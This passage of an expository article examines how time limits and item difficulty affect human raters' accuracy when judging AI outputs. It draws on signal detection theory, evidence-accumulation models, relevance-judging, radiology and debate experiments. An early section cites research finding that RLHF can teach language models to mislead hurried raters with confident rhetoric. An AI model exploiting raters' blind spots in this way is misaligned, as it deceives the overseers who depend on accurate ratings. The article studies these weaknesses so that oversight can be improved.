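# Time limits and task difficulty as causes of error in human ratings of AI work

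## What counts as rater error, and what time and difficulty mean

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. A rater is a person who decides whether an AI output, such as an answer, a program or an argument, is correct or good. Studies also call raters evaluators, annotators or judges. Raters make more mistakes when an output is long, when checking it takes hard reasoning or knowledge they lack, and often when they have little time. We need experiments to find out how many more mistakes they make and which ones extra time would prevent, but the experiments are hard to compare without shared terms.

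### Why people rate, and what their ratings answer to

Developers use some human ratings to score a model, for instance to find out whether a new version is better than the last, and others to train one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human verdicts on a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those verdicts, and then adjust the first model until the reward model scores its outputs highly. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, add that developers also use human labels to train and align AI judges, which rate in place of people.

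A rater's mistake does more harm when ratings are used for training than when they are used only for scoring. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that people often lump together as "quality": whether the output is correct, whether an individual with limited time judges it correct, and how a reward model trained to imitate that person would score it. People have weaknesses as judges, such as overlooking subtle errors, and the reward model inherits them. If confident rhetoric sways raters, the reward model will probably learn to favor it, and training will then lead the language model to produce more of it.

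A rater's verdict counts as an error when it differs from the gold label, the verdict that a study takes as true. For programs, the gold label usually comes from unit tests, automatic checks that run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the correct one. The programming benchmark that Wen and colleagues used has an average of 34 tests per problem. For reading questions, the gold label comes from people. To label *QuALITY*, a set of multiple-choice questions about articles of some 5,000 tokens (word pieces), Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had annotators read the whole article and answer with no time limit. The researchers took the majority vote, counting the question writer's answer as one vote, and discarded questions that had no clear majority or that most annotators found ambiguous. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions.

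A gold label is often itself a human rating, made by people with more time. Pang and colleagues, for example, recruited their hurried and unhurried annotators from the same crowdsourcing site. Comparing two such groups shows how far hurried readers depart from unhurried ones, but it does not reveal mistakes that both groups make.

Gold labels can also be wrong. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) calls such standards "often biased and almost always noisy". *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets are wrong, and in its own audit an incorrect gold answer was the most common fault. Automatic labels can be wrong too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces 27 wrong reference answers out of 300 in a tax benchmark to a single missing line in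 the program that computed them. A rater who never erred would still score only around 96 or 97% against labels of ordinary quality, so small differences between scores near the top of the scale mean little. The wrong labels are probably concentrated among the hard items, since whoever set the labels also found those items hard.

### Two ways to be wrong

A rater makes a false acceptance by passing a wrong output as correct, and a false rejection by marking a correct output as wrong. Many papers call a false acceptance a "false positive". Wen and colleagues, for example, define the human false positive rate as the share of wrong outputs that people judge correct. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, instead uses "false positive" for a reported flaw that does not exist, which is close to a false rejection. It also uses a different denominator,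 dividing false flags by all the flags a system raises on clean papers. As a result, one system's rate rose (from 12 false flags in 131 to 9 in 69) even though it raised fewer false flags.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label, mixes the two errors together. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A rater who passes everything without looking agrees with the gold label 80 times and scores 80%, having caught nothing. Here is that rater beside two who do look:

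| Rater | Wrong outputs caught (of 20) | Correct outputs rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Strict | 15 | 16 | 79% | 25% | 20% |
| Lenient | 8 | 3 | 85% | 60% | about 4% |

The strict rater catches three quarters of the wrong outputs and comes last on accuracy. The reason is the mix of items. If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

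accuracy = 1 − [*w* × false acceptance rate + (1 − *w*) × false rejection rate].

When *w* is 20%, the false rejection rate affects accuracy four times as much as the false acceptance rate. If half the outputs are wrong and the raters' error rates stay the same, the ranking reverses, with the strict rater scoring 77.5%, the lenient one about 68%, and the one who passes everything 50%. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the items were wrong.

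### Noise and lean

The strict and the lenient rater look very different in the table, yet they are about equally good at seeing flaws. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studying perception, gives a way to show this. As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain it, each item leaves the observer with some strength of evidence, and the observer responds "present" when that evidence passes a threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence from items that contain the signal and from items that do not, in units of their common spread. For a rater the signal is a flaw, and

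*d′* = *z*(share of wrong outputs caught) − *z*(share of correct outputs rejected),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The strict rater gets 0.67 + 0.84, the lenient one −0.25 + 1.78, and both come to about 1.5. They differ only in how much suspicion they require before rejecting.

If hurried raters accept more wrong outputs, they may have become less able to spot errors (lower sensitivity) or more willing to accept outputs they are unsure about (a shifted criterion). Skinner and Giesbrecht note that a loss of sensitivity lowers detection and raises false alarms, while a more cautious criterion for reporting a detection lowers both. A study that reports only false acceptances therefore cannot distinguish the two. The remedies differ, because a rater with a misplaced criterion may need new instructions more than extra time.

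Where raters give marks on a scale, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish draw a similar line between random error, which makes scores less reliable, and systematic "rater effects" such as severity, the habit of marking everyone down. They estimate severity with a Rasch model from educational testing:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ.

The left side is the log-odds that an output gets mark *k* rather than the mark below. On the right, *θ* is the output's quality, *δ* is the stringency of the criterion (such as coherence or factual accuracy), *ρ* is the rater's severity, and *τ*ₖ is the rater's own threshold for mark *k*. Random error shrinks as independent ratings accumulate. A lean that every rater has does not shrink, nor does a shared error, which is a mistake that most raters make on the same item.

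### Time allowed, time spent, time needed

The time limit is the most time a rater may spend on one item. Wen and colleagues allowed 3 minutes for a reading question and 10 for a program. In the timed part of their work, Pang and colleagues showed the article for 40 seconds and then gave 5 more seconds to choose an answer.

Time spent is how long a rater actually works on an item, which may be only two minutes of a 10-minute limit. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), raters judge critiques, which are written statements of what is wrong with a position or an output. One rating took them 5 to 15 minutes on average when both texts were short. Time spent is an unreliable measure of how time affects accuracy, because people spend longer on items they find hard. Long times can therefore go with low accuracy even where every extra minute helped.

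The time needed is the time a given rater would take to reach a stated accuracy on a given item. Experimenters can't observe it directly, so they have to estimate it by varying the limit. Whether a limit does harm depends on the time needed. A 3-minute limit is generous for an item that needs one minute and far too short for one that needs twenty. Testing specialists use "speededness" to mean the extent to which a time limit alters a person's performance. Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, contrast speeded exams with power tests, which give nearly everyone enough time to finish.

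For some items, no amount of time is enough. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* quotes the psychologist Thurstone, who defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which that person has an even chance of success "in infinite time". This definition allows for tasks that a person would probably fail even with unlimited time. The same article predicts that working more slowly eventually brings no notable improvement. The evidence rate is how fast looking at an item moves a rater toward the right verdict. It is zero when the rater has nothing left to learn from looking, and negative when a persuasive wrong answer seems better the longer the rater reads it.

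Rater time costs money, so a study or labelling project has an evaluation budget, which is the total rater time or money available for a set of items. One way to divide this budget is to set the same time limit for every item, but people rarely base that limit on how much time the items need.

### Three sources of difficulty

A long supermarket receipt is hard to check because it is long, even though each line is easy. A person who checks each line with 99% reliability has about a 90% chance of getting through ten lines without a slip, but only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call this dimension volume and score it by the time a fully competent person would need. Each level represents roughly ten times the work of the one below, so level 2 covers 1 to 10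 minutes and level 3 covers 10 to 100 minutes.

A task can be difficult because of the depth of reasoning it requires. An example is checking the claim that no seating plan can satisfy the wishes of eight dinner guests. The claim and the wishes are short and anyone can understand them, but checking the claim means working through cases that each depend on the last, and one mistake spoils the result.

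An item is specialised if checking it needs knowledge that the rater lacks and cannot quickly acquire. A one-line translation into Finnish is short and needs no long chain of deduction, but a rater who knows no Finnish could not check it even after studying it for an hour. Zhou and colleagues grade knowledge by the level of schooling that normally supplies it, from elementary school to graduate study. Whether an item is specialised depends on the rater, and some experiments make use of this. In sandwiching, non-experts oversee a model that knows more than they do but less than the experts who check the result.

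More time lets a rater finish the receipt, may be enough for the seating problem, and doesn't help with the Finnish sentence. Real outputs usually combine all three kinds of demand, and in the tasks that Zhou and colleagues scored, volume tended to rise with the other demands. Their scales also measure how demanding a task is to do, but a rater only has to check the result, and a seating plan that works is quick to check even if it took a long time to find.

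### Chance levels

A person who guesses blindly is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Zhou and colleagues call the probability that a guess fails "unguessability", which is 75% for a four-option question. So 60% accuracy suggests less knowledge on a two-option task than on a four-option one. A common correction assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses at random, and rescales accuracy *a* against chance level *g* as (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). By this formula, a rater with 60% accuracy knew 20% of the answers on the two-option task, or about 47% on the four-option task.

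The correction is rough, because people rule out silly options before they guess, but it still matters in practice. Wen and colleagues cut the QuALITY questions from four options to two, keeping the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so their raters' accuracy isn't directly comparable with figures from the original format. For accept-or-reject verdicts, coin-flipping gives 50% accuracy, but in the example of the 100 outputs a rater could score 80% without effort, so the baseline to beat is 80%.

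### Hard for whom?

Researchers usually measure an item's difficulty by counting how many people or models get it wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that fail the problem, and notes that the value depends on the group. *DARE* (2026), which studies software repair by AI agents, likewise notes that a failure rate describes difficulty for the agents tested rather than a fixed property of the task. Difficulty also depends on the rules for success, since a task that is hard with one attempt may be much easier with several (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026).

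In a study of rater error, it is circular to define hard items as those that raters failed, because "raters fail more on hard items" is then true by definition. QuALITY's hard subset has this problem, since it consists of the questions that most of its timed annotators got wrong. Selecting questions this way also includes some that raters failed through bad luck. If each of five annotators has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority will still get it wrong about 32% of the time, and a new group would then find the question easier than its "hard" label suggests. Failure rates are informative when one group's failures predict another's, because that result is not guaranteed by the definition.

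Avoiding this circularity requires a measure of difficulty that isn't derived from the errors under study. The simplest is length in words. Another is the time a skilled person takes. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point to the hours a software engineer needs for a problem as a scale for comparing people and machines. Pang and colleagues asked their untimed annotators how much of the article each question required, from a sentence or two up to most of it, but the annotators agreed only weakly with one another. Zhou and colleagues use rubrics that score length, reasoning and knowledge separately, from the item alone, before anyone attempts it. These scores also rest on judgement. A language model applied the rubrics at scale, and its scores closely tracked the consensus of five people, but neither can be checked against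 a true level of difficulty.

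## How accuracy changes with the time a rater has

People make more mistakes when they hurry. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. They have measured it for more than a century, mostly on choices that take about a second. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, dates the first measurement for choices to 1911, when Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. Henmon sorted the answers by how long they had taken and found that accuracy varied systematically with time.

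Later experimenters set the time themselves. In one experiment that Heitz describes, people had to name the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH before a deadline of 200 to 700 milliseconds. At the shortest deadlines they did little better than chance. With more time, accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off. People with high and low working-memory scores were equally accurate at the shortest deadlines and about equally accurate at the longest, but the high scorers needed less time to reach that level.

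An experimenter who tested only one deadline in the middle of that range would have seen one group do worse without being able to tell why. At a single time limit, a slow rater can look the same as a rater who will never get the item right, though extra time helps only the slow one.

### A model of accumulating evidence

The simplest explanation of such curves comes from statistics. Alan Turing, Abraham Wald and others worked out how to decide between two hypotheses by taking one noisy observation after another, and in 1960 Stone turned their method into a model of human choice.

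Suppose a rater has to decide whether an output is correct, and that either verdict is equally likely to be right. Each moment of looking adds a little evidence to a running total that starts at zero. On average the total moves toward the right verdict by *v* per second, which is the evidence rate. Each moment also adds random noise of size *s*. After *t* seconds the total follows a normal distribution with mean *vt* and standard deviation *s*√*t*. If the deadline falls at that moment, the rater chooses whichever side the total is on, so

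accuracy = Φ(*v*√*t* / *s*),

where Φ gives the share of the standard normal curve that lies below a value. Time helps because the evidence grows in proportion to *t* and the noise only in proportion to √*t*.

Turning the formula round gives the time needed for a chosen accuracy:

*t* = (*z* *s* / *v*)²,

where *z* is about 1.28 for 90% accuracy. The time needed therefore grows as 1/*v*², and an item that yields evidence half as fast takes four times as long. The table shows what this means for four kinds of item, with *v*/*s* measured per square root of a second.

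| *v*/*s* | 15 seconds | 45 seconds | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | Time needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78% | 91% | over 99% | over 99% | 41 seconds |
| 0.1 | 65% | 75% | 91% | 99% | 164 seconds |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | never |
| −0.05 | 42% | 37% | 25% | 11% | never |

A 45-second limit is long enough for the easiest of these items but much too short for the next easiest. No limit is long enough for items with a zero or negative evidence rate.

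Extra time also has diminishing returns on any one item. At *v*/*s* = 0.2, a rater needs about 11 seconds to reach 75% accuracy, 41 for 90%, 68 for 95% and 135 for 99%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity is *d′* = 2(*v*/*s*)√*t*, so quadrupling the time should double *d′*, which experiments can test.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate, which suits a blurry picture better than a long document. Suppose a rater checks a supermarket receipt with 100 lines, one of them wrong, at two seconds per line. They learn very little about whether the receipt is correct until they reach the wrong line and know that it isn't. A 45-second limit lets them check 22 lines, which gives them a 22% chance of finding the error, and a 90-second limit gives them a 45% chance. The chance grows in proportion to time until 200 seconds, when they have checked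 every line.

The model also assumes that the noise in one moment is independent of the noise in the next, so that slips average out. This assumption fails when a rater misremembers a rule of grammar, because they will apply the wrong rule on every rereading. The basic model also ignores forgetting. If a rater loses a fraction *k* of the accumulated evidence each second, accuracy levels off at Φ((*v*/*s*)√(2/*k*)). At *v*/*s* = 0.2 and a loss of 5% a second, accuracy levels off at about 90%, however long the time limit is.

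Averages over many items can also mislead. If half the items have *v*/*s* = 0.2 and the other half have zero, average accuracy rises toward 75% and levels off, because raters with enough time get nearly all of the first half right and guess on the second. Looking only at the average, a reader could mistake this for a 75% ceiling on every item.

A larger worry is that psychologists developed and tested the model on quick perceptual choices, whereas a rater who spends ten minutes on a program reads it, guesses what it does and works through cases. The square-root curve is probably a fair guide to the general shape, but anyone who uses it to set a time limit should test that limit on the actual task.

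### Timed relevance judging

Researchers who build search engines pay people to judge whether documents meet a stated information need, a task fairly close to rating AI answers. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, put time limits on this task and reported that judgments were best at 25 to 30 seconds per document, better than with no limit. That result contradicts the simple model, in which a time limit can only reduce accuracy. Maddalena's full description of the four experiments, in *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, includes details that change what the result means.

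The gold labels were four-level relevance grades from an earlier project led by Sormunen. Maddalena measured agreement with these grades using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the first experiment, crowd workers in the United States and India judged eight documents each and took as long as they liked. Half of the judgments took about 13 seconds or less, and the slowest took around ten minutes. Agreement was highest for judgments that took between about 5 and 25 seconds.

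The second experiment gave each worker two documents at each time limit, in the order 30, 15, 7 and 3 seconds. Among American workers, kappa was 0.43 at 30 seconds, 0.52 at 15, 0.51 at 7 and 0.39 at 3. The lower kappa at 30 seconds may only reflect lack of practice, because everyone started with that limit and workers in the first experiment had also done worse on their first couple of documents. Lack of practice does not easily explain the drop at 3 seconds, because workers had had the most practice by then.

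In the third experiment, workers judged the documents from the first experiment with a limit of either 15 or 30 seconds throughout, and they could answer early. In the fourth, each document stayed on the screen for a set time, and workers could not move on until it ended.

| Rule | Kappa, US | Kappa, India |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
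| Exactly 6 seconds, 25 votes per document | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Exactly 25 seconds, 6 votes | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Exactly 30 seconds, 5 votes | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 50 seconds, 3 votes | 0.48 | 0.49 |

A maximum time alone hardly changed agreement with these labels. Agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.61 when American workers had to look for exactly 30 seconds, but more than three quarters of the verdicts in the first experiment had taken less time than that. The requirement therefore made most raters look longer than they would have chosen to. The best-known result in favour of limiting time is probably, in large part, evidence that spending more time helps.

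The fall beyond 30 seconds is also weaker than it looks, because Maddalena held the total viewing time per document at 150 seconds, so longer displays came with fewer votes. In a comparison with three votes at every display time, agreement rose until about 30 seconds and then roughly levelled off. American workers scored 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25 and 0.61 at 30, and differences of that size between neighbouring times make it hard to identify the best one.

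A real limit could still help in some settings. Maddalena suggests that too much time may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers. The model's *t* counts seconds of attention, but a crowdsourcing site records seconds on the clock, and a worker given ten minutes may spend nine of them on something else. An exact display time also removes a reason to rush, because crowd workers are usually paid by the task and would otherwise gain by finishing early.

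Agreement was clearly lower on the two most technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning, but the best display time was about the same as for the others. If raters had only been gathering evidence more slowly on these topics, the best time should have been longer. The similar times suggest that the highest agreement raters can reach is lower on technical topics, though this is based on only five topics.

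*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) reports a better-controlled test. In a laboratory, 48 people, nearly all of them students, each judged the relevance of 120 documents, half of which were relevant. Each person judged 40 documents under each time limit (15, 30 and 60 seconds), and the order of the limits was balanced across people. Accuracy was 70% at 15 seconds, 70% at 30 and 72% at 60, and the difference was not statistically significant. With 1,920 verdicts under each limit, the margin of error on the difference is roughly three percentage points, so these raters can't have been much more accurate with 60 seconds than with 15.

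However, raters did not use most of the extra time. The longest limit was four times the shortest, but the average time spent rose only from 9 seconds to 17, and raters overran the 60-second limit on only 2% of documents. Sensitivity (*d′*) rose from 1.12 to 1.29. If it had grown with the square root of the time spent, it would have reached about 1.54. This suggests that the later seconds improved sensitivity less than the formula implies, though the test is rough because raters mostly chose when to stop.

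Time had a clearer effect on which mistakes people made. As the limit grew, the share of irrelevant documents that they accepted as relevant fell from 30% to 26% to 23%, a highly significant change. The share of relevant documents they accepted also fell a little, from 68% to 64%. Hurried raters said "relevant" more readily, and since half of the documents were relevant, the two changes nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figure. (Rahbariasl describes raters as becoming more liberal with more time, but the rates show the reverse, and the formula given there for the criterion lacks its usual minus sign.) Someone who tracked only accuracy would have concluded that a 15-second limit did no harm, although false acceptances were about a third higher than under the longest limit.

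Difficulty affected accuracy much more than the time limit did. Rahbariasl had sorted the documents in advance by how highly a set of search systems ranked them, which gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the raters. Among the documents that the systems had ranked low, people correctly judged 86% of the irrelevant ones but only 57% of the relevant ones. Showing one well-chosen paragraph instead of the whole document raised the evidence rate, in the model's terms, and cut the average time from 14.9 to 10.6 seconds with no loss of accuracy (72% against 70%).

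### Labels in a tenth of a second, and radiologists at double speed

Some judgments take very little time. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, showed workers a stream of images for a tenth of a second each and asked them to press the space bar whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. Workers pressed late, often several images after the dog had gone, and missed some dogs, as the researchers had told them to expect in the instructions.

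Krishna and colleagues recovered the labels by showing the same images to several workers in different random orders. A late press then falls on a different image for each worker, but all the presses come shortly after the same dog. The researchers used a statistical model of each worker's delay to convert the presses into a probability for each image. Five workers who spent a tenth of a second each on an image reached 97% precision, the same as three workers who took 1.7 seconds each. This cut the total viewing time per image from 5.1 seconds to half a second.

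The method preserves precision, the share of images labelled "dog" that show one, by giving up some recall, the share of all dog images that workers find. This suits someone collecting dog pictures from millions of images, but it would be a poor choice for finding flaws in AI outputs, where every miss is a false acceptance. The method also relies on workers making different mistakes, so it can't remove errors they share.

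Radiologists are a better guide to how hurrying affects experts on hard material. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* reports on a pilot study in which five radiologists each read 12 scans at their normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, twice as fast. The researchers assigned the sets at random. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse when hurried. Five of the misses at the faster speed were on the simplest cases, so hurrying made them miss obvious findings as well as subtle ones.

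The accumulation model predicts that halving the time raises a 10% error rate to about 18%. With 60 cases at each speed, the pilot is too small to distinguish 18% from 27%. The model also assumes a choice between two options, which reading a scan is not. A count of misses doesn't show whether the radiologists saw less or became quicker to call a scan normal. Still, because the experimenters set the speed, the extra misses are reasonable evidence that hurrying caused harm.

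Records from ordinary practice are harder to interpret. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which speed appeared to matter less than other human and technical factors. But the radiologists may well have read fast when the scans were easy, which could hide an effect of speed. AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* covers a study by a Dutch team led by Kasalak, which found that radiologists worked 21% harder on the days when they made an error. Pressure could explain this, but so could the greater number of chances to err on a busy day. Even if the error rate per scan never changed, days with an error would tend to be busier than average.

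### Each item has its own curve

*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) examines how accuracy is related to the time a worker spends on each item. Crowd workers in the United States and India judged whether a web entry matched a name in a news article. Overall, very fast and very slow judgments were the least accurate. Among American workers, the most accurate judgments took between 80 and 1,500 seconds.

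That range fits few individual items well. Indian workers gave their best verdicts on the name "Switzerland", which they could match at a glance, after 5 to 20 seconds. "Southern Avenue" is ambiguous, so a worker may need to open the page and read it. Venanzi and colleagues had enough verdicts to examine 13 items separately. People who took longer were significantly more accurate on three items and significantly less accurate on two, with no clear relation on the other eight. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 13 tests, so at least some of the variation is probably real.

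The workers chose their own times, which ran from accepting a task to submitting it and so included any breaks. On the two items with a falling curve, those who took longest may have been confused or away from the task, so the curves don't show that extra time made ratings less accurate.

### Why slow verdicts are often wrong

To see why time spent is an unreliable guide to accuracy, drop the deadline from the accumulation model and let raters stop when they feel sure enough, which means when the running total reaches a threshold *a* on either side. Then

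share of wrong verdicts = 1 / (1 + e^(2*va*/*s*²)),

average time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*s*²).

Now take a hasty rater and a careful one whose threshold is twice as high, and give them three items that yield evidence at different rates. With *s* = 1 and thresholds of about 5.5 and 11, the formulas give:

| Item | Hasty rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (*v* = 0.2) | 90% right, 22 seconds | 99% right, 54 seconds |
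| Harder (*v* = 0.1) | 75% right, 27 seconds | 90% right, 88 seconds |
| Hopeless (*v* = 0) | 50% right, 30 seconds | 50% right, 121 seconds |

Down either column of the table, slower verdicts are less accurate, because hard items take longer and still go wrong more often. In the first two rows, the careful rater's verdicts are slower but more accurate, because that rater waits for more evidence. Raters who struggle collect evidence more slowly than others do on the same item, so they are both slower and more often wrong. Within any one cell, the model predicts no relation between time and accuracy, since right and wrong verdicts take equally long on average. Across all verdicts, the correlation can therefore be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on the mix of items and people.

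(The hasty rater reaches 90% on the easy item in 22 seconds on average, against 41 with a fixed deadline. Stopping when sure saves time whenever the evidence happens to come in quickly.)

As expected, real data show no simple relation between the time raters take and their accuracy. Rahbariasl reviews a 2011 study in which Wang had eight students judge legal documents at rates of between 13 and 83 an hour. The students took longer on documents that seemed difficult and judged them less accurately, but speed and accuracy showed no detectable correlation overall. The relation was slightly positive on one topic, negative on another, and absent on two. Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, found that crowd workers who judged 30 documents in under 500 seconds, or about 17 seconds each, all stayed below 80% accuracy.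 Most of those who took between 500 and 1,800 seconds scored between 60% and 100%. Very short times are a reasonable warning sign of poor work, but longer times are little guide to its quality.

Heitz uses simulated data to show why comparing fast and slow answers within one deadline can be misleading about the effect of allowing more time. In the simulation, average accuracy rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as the deadline gets longer, so more time helps. But within a single deadline, slower answers can be more accurate than faster ones, equally accurate or less accurate, depending only on whether errors are faster or slower than correct answers. An analyst with data from just one deadline could wrongly conclude that giving people less time improves their accuracy.

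### How to show that time is the cause

To measure how time affects accuracy, an experimenter has to assign a time limit at random to each pairing of a rater and an item, then compare verdicts by the limit assigned. Comparing them by the time spent, or leaving out raters who finished early, would mix the effect of the limit with the effects of item difficulty and rater diligence. In *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015) use this kind of manipulation to measure how much effort a task takes. They give workers different amounts of time, plot the error rate against the time allowed, and use the area under the curve as a measure of effort, which can help set a fair price for the task.

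Testing two time limits can show that time matters, but not the shape of the curve. Heitz says that describing a curve takes at least three limits, and notes that experimenters often use five to eight, covering more than the range of times people take without a limit. Most of Rahbariasl's raters finished well within even the 30-second limit, so only the shortest limit put much pressure on them. The order of the limits should vary between raters, unlike in Maddalena's study, where the limits were given in descending order.

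The experimenter also has to choose whether to tell raters the time limit in advance. Raters who know they have 30 seconds can decide beforehand to settle for less evidence. They can't plan this way if the output disappears at an unpredictable moment and they must answer at once, so that method comes closer to measuring how fast evidence builds up. Heitz cites a comparison of the two methods in the same people, which found surprisingly similar curves of accuracy against time, with somewhat lower performance when the signal was unpredictable. For a labelling project, an announced limit is more useful to test, since real raters will know theirs.

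Experiments also need to vary the difficulty of the items, using a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the raters' own errors. In the accumulation model, giving raters 3 minutes instead of 45 seconds raises accuracy from 91% to over 99% on the easiest items, from 75% to 91% on harder ones, and not at all on hopeless ones. Three studies that each used one kind of item could therefore correctly report a small benefit, a large benefit and no benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, an experimenter needs about 1,100 independent verdicts under each time limit at each level of difficulty, and more if the same few raters supply them all.

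## Long texts and the reading-comprehension experiments

The documents in the relevance-judging experiments were mostly short enough to skim in half a minute. But a rater who has a minute or two to check an answer against a 5,000-word story never sees most of the text. Several teams have studied this problem with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles that Pang and colleagues collected. In two experiments from 2022, raters who saw arguments for both answers were no more accurate than raters who saw none. In two later experiments, such arguments helped a great deal. The earlier and later experiments had different time limits, but they also differed in almost every other way.

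### One set of questions, with and without a limit

Each question has four options, and most of the articles are science-fiction stories. Pang and colleagues hired 22 question writers, half of whom had taught English or literature. The writers earned a bonus for every question that careful readers got right and most hurried readers got wrong.

Five raters answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and its options for as long as they liked, but once they opened the article they had 45 seconds to read it or search it with their browser. They chose the right option 48.2% of the time, compared with 91.2% for annotators from the same pool of 45 people who had no time limit. That gap is far larger than any effect of time in the relevance-judging experiments.

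The 91.2% slightly overstates accuracy, since those annotators' own votes helped set the gold labels. As a fairer check, Pang and colleagues had three new annotators answer each of 367 questions about 20 articles, again with no time limit. The new annotators' majority vote matched the gold label on 93.5% of the questions (97.0% of easy ones and 89.1% of hard ones).

The hard questions are defined as those that most hurried raters missed, so only the unhurried result is independent evidence about difficulty. New readers with plenty of time got 10.9% of the hard questions wrong, against 3.0% of the others. With so few questions, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 13 percentage points. Some of the gap may also come from the gold labels, since annotators were a little less likely to rate a hard question as clear and answerable (92.8% against 95.1%).

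Unhurried annotators took 50 to 60 minutes to read an article and answer all 20 questions about it, or about three minutes per question. They spent roughly four times as long per question as the hurried raters and were nearly twice as accurate. The time per question was this low because they read the article once for all 20 questions. A project that asks only one question about each article would need a full reading for every question.

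The hurried raters also improved with practice. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, with the same 45-second limit. The questions probably did not get easier, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried raters got wrong. More likely, the raters learned better ways to search.

### Ninety seconds and two arguments

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a minimal version in which people wrote the arguments and did not respond to each other. They cut each QuALITY question to two options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. For each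 option, a professional writer who had read the story wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations to support it.

The raters were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with the story and then 30 more to choose an answer. Each worker rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the snippets, and the story with both snippets and arguments. No worker judged the same question twice.

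Raters did best with snippets and no arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. Accuracy on these questions was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions. Snippets also cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54, so they clearly raised the evidence rate. With arguments added, the median was 57 seconds.

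The time limit may partly explain why the arguments did not help. Two full-length arguments total about 175 words, and the snippets add about 200. At 250 words a minute, reading all of this would take the full 90 seconds and leave no time for the story. Some raters also stopped trusting the arguments. Of 91 raters surveyed, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after too many had misled them.

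### Why a second minute hardly mattered

Before the main experiment, Parrish and colleagues tested time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds on a smaller group of raters. They concluded that the choice of limit made "virtually no difference", which seems to contradict the large effect of time in QuALITY.

The paper's main text and appendix are not quite consistent about this pilot. The main text reports that people tended to be slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. The appendix reports a very small gain from the move to 90 seconds, and then an increase in accuracy with longer limits that was largest for raters who had only the story. Both could be true if accuracy rose with the story alone and fell in the other conditions, but the paper does not say so.

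The design makes small differences hard to interpret. Every question in the first round had a 60-second limit. In the second round, half of the questions had 60 seconds and half had 90, and in the third, half had 90 and half had 120. Comparing 60 seconds with 120 therefore means comparing different rounds. Between rounds, the raters gained practice and the writers received feedback on which arguments had worked. Either change could hide an effect of time or be mistaken for one.

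Even a perfect experiment would probably have found little, as a simple model of reading shows. Suppose a story takes 20 minutes to read and the answer lies in one short passage. A rater who reaches that passage answers correctly, and one who doesn't tosses a coin. If *c* is the share of the story that the rater has read, then

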